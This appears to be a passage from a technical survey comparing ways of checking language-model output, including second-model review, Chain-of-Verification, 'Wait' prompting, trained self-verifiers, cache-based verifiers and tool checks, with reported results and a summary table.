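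One review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the injected errors, while two reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7%. Of the errors found by at least one review in a pair, both reviews found about 52% when the pair was two independent Opus reviews and 46% when it was an Opus review and a GPT-5.4 review.

The benefit could come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than a different one. On the 29 texts where Song could make the comparison, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, but the difference is not significant. These totals also exclude false alarms, which add up when a developer combines two lists of findings.

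A weak second reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored between 24% and 27%, no better than a single review by Opus 4.6 in the original conversation. Another model can also lack knowledge that the model that wrote the text has. By a rough keyword count, 187 of the other models' 1,995 false alarms came from this lack of knowledge, and most of those wrongly claimed that some tool or feature didn't exist.

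All of this concerns injected errors. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied errors that models had made themselves. They had 21 open models from four families judge their own and one another's answers to nine sets of problems, and measured what they call verifier gain:

gain = (share of accepted answers that are right) − (share of all answers that are right)

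If Gemma 3 27B kept answering each trivia question until it accepted one of its own answers, with no limit on attempts, its accuracy would improve by about 6 percentage points.

On average, the gain was smallest when models judged their own answers, slightly larger when they judged other models in the same family, and largest when they judged models from other families. The gain also fell as the judge's answers became more similar to those of the model it was judging. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept their own wrong answers. Some of the gap between self-checks and checks across families may have another cause. When a strong model judges other families, many of the answers come from weaker models, whose mistakes are easier to spot and whose accuracy has more room to improve.

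### Hiding the draft from the model

In two methods from 2023, a model checks its own draft without seeing it. In *Chain-of-Verification*, by Dhuliawala and colleagues, the model writes a draft, lists questions that would test the facts in it, answers them without the draft, and then revises. For instance, if the draft lists someone as a politician born in New York, the model asks itself where that person was born.

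Dhuliawala and colleagues had Llama 65B check its answers to questions that ask for a list. The share of listed items that were right rose from 17% to 36%, because the average number of wrong items per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68. The check also removed some right items, and their average number per list fell from 0.59 to 0.38.

*SelfCheck*, by Miao and colleagues, applies a similar idea to mathematics. For each step of a solution, the model works out what the step was meant to achieve and which earlier results it needs. It then writes the step again without seeing the original and compares the two versions. The comparisons give the whole solution a confidence score, which sets its weight in a vote among several solutions.

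Writing a step again works well against slips but much less well against planned errors. If a model gives a particular wrong answer with probability q, a second, independent attempt repeats it with probability q, so comparing the two exposes the error with probability 1 − q. If the model knows the capital of Australia but writes "Sydney" by accident 2% of the time, a second attempt will differ from that error 98% of the time. If it believes the capital is Sydney and says so 90% of the time, a second attempt will differ only 10% of the time. Hiding the draft prevents the model from copying it but doesn't correct the mistaken belief.

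*Chain-of-Verification* partly avoids this problem by asking the model a different question about each item in its answer. A model that lists the wrong people when asked for politicians born in New York may still answer correctly when asked where each of them was born. Llama 65B answered about 70% of these individual questions correctly, but only 17% of the names in its lists were right. The method fails when the same false information determines the answer to both questions.

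*S²R* (2025), which trains models to verify and correct themselves, reports that later models still tend to check an answer by solving the problem again. It therefore also tested "confirmative" checks, in which a model is prompted to verify an answer without re-solving the problem.

### Making the model continue

A much simpler method is to add the word "Wait" after an error. When Tsui appended it to errors planted in the models' own turns, the self-correction blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average. For Qwen3-32B without its reasoning mode, average accuracy after an error rose from 4.5% to 79.3%, compared with 89.4% in reasoning mode. Appending "But" or "However" also helped, though less.

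The word "Wait" seems to work differently from moving the error to a user's message. Tsui found that "Wait" barely shifts the states of two small models along the direction that separates an error in the model's own output from one in a user's message. A simple explanation is that a model can end its turn after "The answer is 3." but can hardly stop after "Wait", which usually introduces a correction in ordinary text.

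That association could also make a model abandon a right answer. Tsui's main tests don't show how often this happens, because every answer before "Wait" was wrong.

Training can produce similar behavior without a prompt. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces that contained corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. Although more than 98% of the traces were not about mathematics, the model's accuracy after an error in its own turn rose from 2% to 36% on the school mathematics set.

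The 76% figure slightly overstates the improvement. Accuracy after an error in a user's message also fell, from about 65% to 56% on the same problems, which alone would have shrunk the blind spot a little.

### Training a model to judge its answers

Traces of this kind teach a model to write corrections, while other methods reward it for recognizing when one is needed. *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers* (2025) reports that separate, general-purpose verifiers only marginally improve the results of a model that has had reinforcement learning on a particular kind of problem. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between the model's solutions and those the verifiers were trained on.

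Zhang (2025) presented a method that trains one model to solve problems and judge its own solutions in the same process. When in use, the model writes several solutions, scores each one and counts the scores as votes. Zhang reports that the trained model verified answers more accurately than GPT-4o. The experiments used models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

In *ReVISE* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2025), the model finishes an answer and then writes one of two special tokens, which either ends the reply or starts a revision. Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns to prefer the ending after a right answer and the revision after a wrong one. In the second, it also learns to follow a wrong answer with a correct solution. The probability c of the ending then serves as a measure of confidence. If the model answers a question several times, it chooses the answer y with the largest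 total:

score(y) = sum of c over all attempts that gave y

Llama-3.2-1B trained with ReVISE solved 28.1% of a set of school mathematics problems with one attempt per problem, compared with 26.2% for the best alternative training method. With three attempts, the figures were 31.3% and 27.1%, but only the ReVISE model weighted its votes by confidence. On harder problems, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 30.8% to 33.6% with one attempt.

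Both methods need problems with known answers, which is also why they could catch planned errors. Labels based on those answers show which of the model's answers were wrong, including those it would have judged correct. The benefit may not extend to subjects where nobody can supply such labels.

Better verification doesn't necessarily lead to much better answers. *Trust, But Verify* (2025), which also trains solving and verification together, reports up to 2.8 times higher verification accuracy but improvements of only 0.2% and 1.9% over simple majority voting. The training may still help in another way, since *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that learning to verify also improved a model's solutions, whereas learning to solve problems didn't improve its verification.

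Reasoning models may have less to gain from a separate check because they already check as they go. Lu and colleagues searched for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. They suggest this is why the newer models improved so little when verifying their own answers.

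### Verifiers that read the cache

A verifier normally has to process the whole text before judging it. When the verifier is based on the model that wrote the text, most of this work repeats what the model has already done. In *KV-PRM* (Kuang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the verifier avoids this repetition by reading the states the model cached while writing. After a step in the solution, it adds a question mark and computes one more token with a small set of additional trained weights. The score comes from the probabilities it assigns to a plus and a minus sign.

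An ordinary verifier compares each token in a text with all the earlier ones, so the work for a text of L tokens grows roughly with L². The single added token needs only about L comparisons. Kuang and colleagues report up to 5,000 times less computation for scoring. For a text of 4,096 tokens and a model with 8 billion parameters, scoring took 4.6 milliseconds instead of 172.

Accuracy stayed about the same. When the scores guided a search for solutions to mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B solved 69.6% with the cache verifier and 68.9% with a verifier that read the text. Neither verifier was better in every test; in one search on a 30-problem competition, Qwen3-4B solved two fewer problems with the cache verifier.

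The method needs access to the cache, which outside users of closed models don't have. It also works best when the writer and verifier have the same architecture. Kuang and colleagues built an adapter that lets a verifier read the cache of a model from another family, but average accuracy in the searches was 2.1 to 4.6 points lower.

Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation*, use a similar design to judge a solution at any point while the model is writing it. They don't have labels for individual tokens, so they start from a neutral score of 0.5 and move it steadily toward the final result. For token t of a solution with T tokens, the training target is

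cₜ = 0.5 + (y − 0.5) · t/T

where y is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Zhuang and colleagues had Qwen3-4B write 128 solutions to each problem from a 2024 mathematics competition. A majority vote was right 75.4% of the time. When they discarded the lower-scoring half and weighted the remaining votes by score, accuracy rose to 83.3%. When they instead asked the model whether each answer was correct and used its probability of "yes" as the score, accuracy was 79.1%. Stopping weak solutions early can also reduce the number of tokens generated by up to 90%.

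The scores were less reliable for choosing a single solution. Picking the highest-scoring one gave the right answer 73.4% of the time, less often than the majority vote. On the 2025 competition, this method was right 53.9% of the time, compared with 66.5% for one of the verifiers that read the text.

Kuang and colleagues argue that the cache contains more information than the text. Strictly speaking, this can't be true for a verifier that has the same model and the full transcript, because the transcript determines the states in the cache. Kuang and colleagues rely on this when they rebuild the cache from the text for training. The cache gives the verifier computation that is already done, in a form it can use with little further compute.

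In the text-based version of Kuang and colleagues' verifier, the additional weights act on every token, so training can change how the verifier interprets the problem. In the cache version, they act only on the last token, and all the earlier states come from the unchanged writer. If the writer misread a condition, the states after it may already hold conclusions based on that misreading. Li's models followed such stored conclusions even when the fact in the prompt contradicted them.

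Neither group tested for inherited mistakes, so the danger is still an inference. Their verifiers were trained on solutions with known outcomes and may have learned to recognize states that tend to precede wrong answers. The two versions were also similarly accurate, which suggests that any extra harm is small on average, at least in mathematics.

### Checks outside the model

A model can also use something that doesn't share its weights, such as a code interpreter, a calculator or a search engine, for part of the check. In *CRITIC* (2024), Gou and colleagues had models write an answer, test it with a tool, criticize it using the result and revise it. This raised ChatGPT's accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems by an average of 7 percentage points.

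An interpreter runs the program as written, whatever the model intended. It will expose a slip such as a wrong variable name if the program crashes or produces a visibly wrong result. It can also expose a mistake in what the model meant to write, if the expected result comes from a reliable source. This is why a program that checked solutions helped GPT-4 in Stechly and colleagues' experiments, when GPT-4's own verdicts often didn't.

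A calculation in Python will have correct arithmetic even if the model misunderstood the question. Where possible, the expected results should come from the user, the specification or a separate implementation, as they should for tests that a model writes for its own code.

Looking something up has similar limits. Song had every reference in the paper on second models checked against bibliographic databases, which would expose an invented paper but not a real one that doesn't support the claim it is cited for. When Song compared the citations in *Cross-Context Review* with their sources, some descriptions of earlier results also needed correction.

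The table shows what each method changes about a check.

| Method | Removes the stored plan? | Removes the "own turn" label? | Adds different knowledge? | Forces re-reading? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh-session review | Yes, but the model forms new predictions as it reads | Yes | No | Yes |
| Another round of review | Only if it takes place in a new session | Only if it takes place in a new session | No | Yes, but with more false alarms |
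| Review by a different model | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the reviewer is strong enough | Yes |
| Check questions without the draft | Yes, while the model answers them | Yes, while the model answers them | No, but can bring out knowledge the draft didn't use | Only when the model compares the answers with the draft |
| Writing a step again | Yes, but the same weights may rebuild it | Yes, during the second attempt | No | Only for the comparison |
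| Adding "Wait" | No | No | No | No, but makes the model continue |
| Training on corrections | No | No | Mostly teaches a habit | No, but makes it more likely |
| Training to judge answers | No | No | Yes, through known answers | No |
| Verifier on cached states | No | No | Yes, through known answers | No |
| Running code or looking up facts | Yes, for the part that the tool checks | Yes, since the tool ignores it | Yes, if the expected result is independent | Code: yes. Lookup: only for the claim in question |
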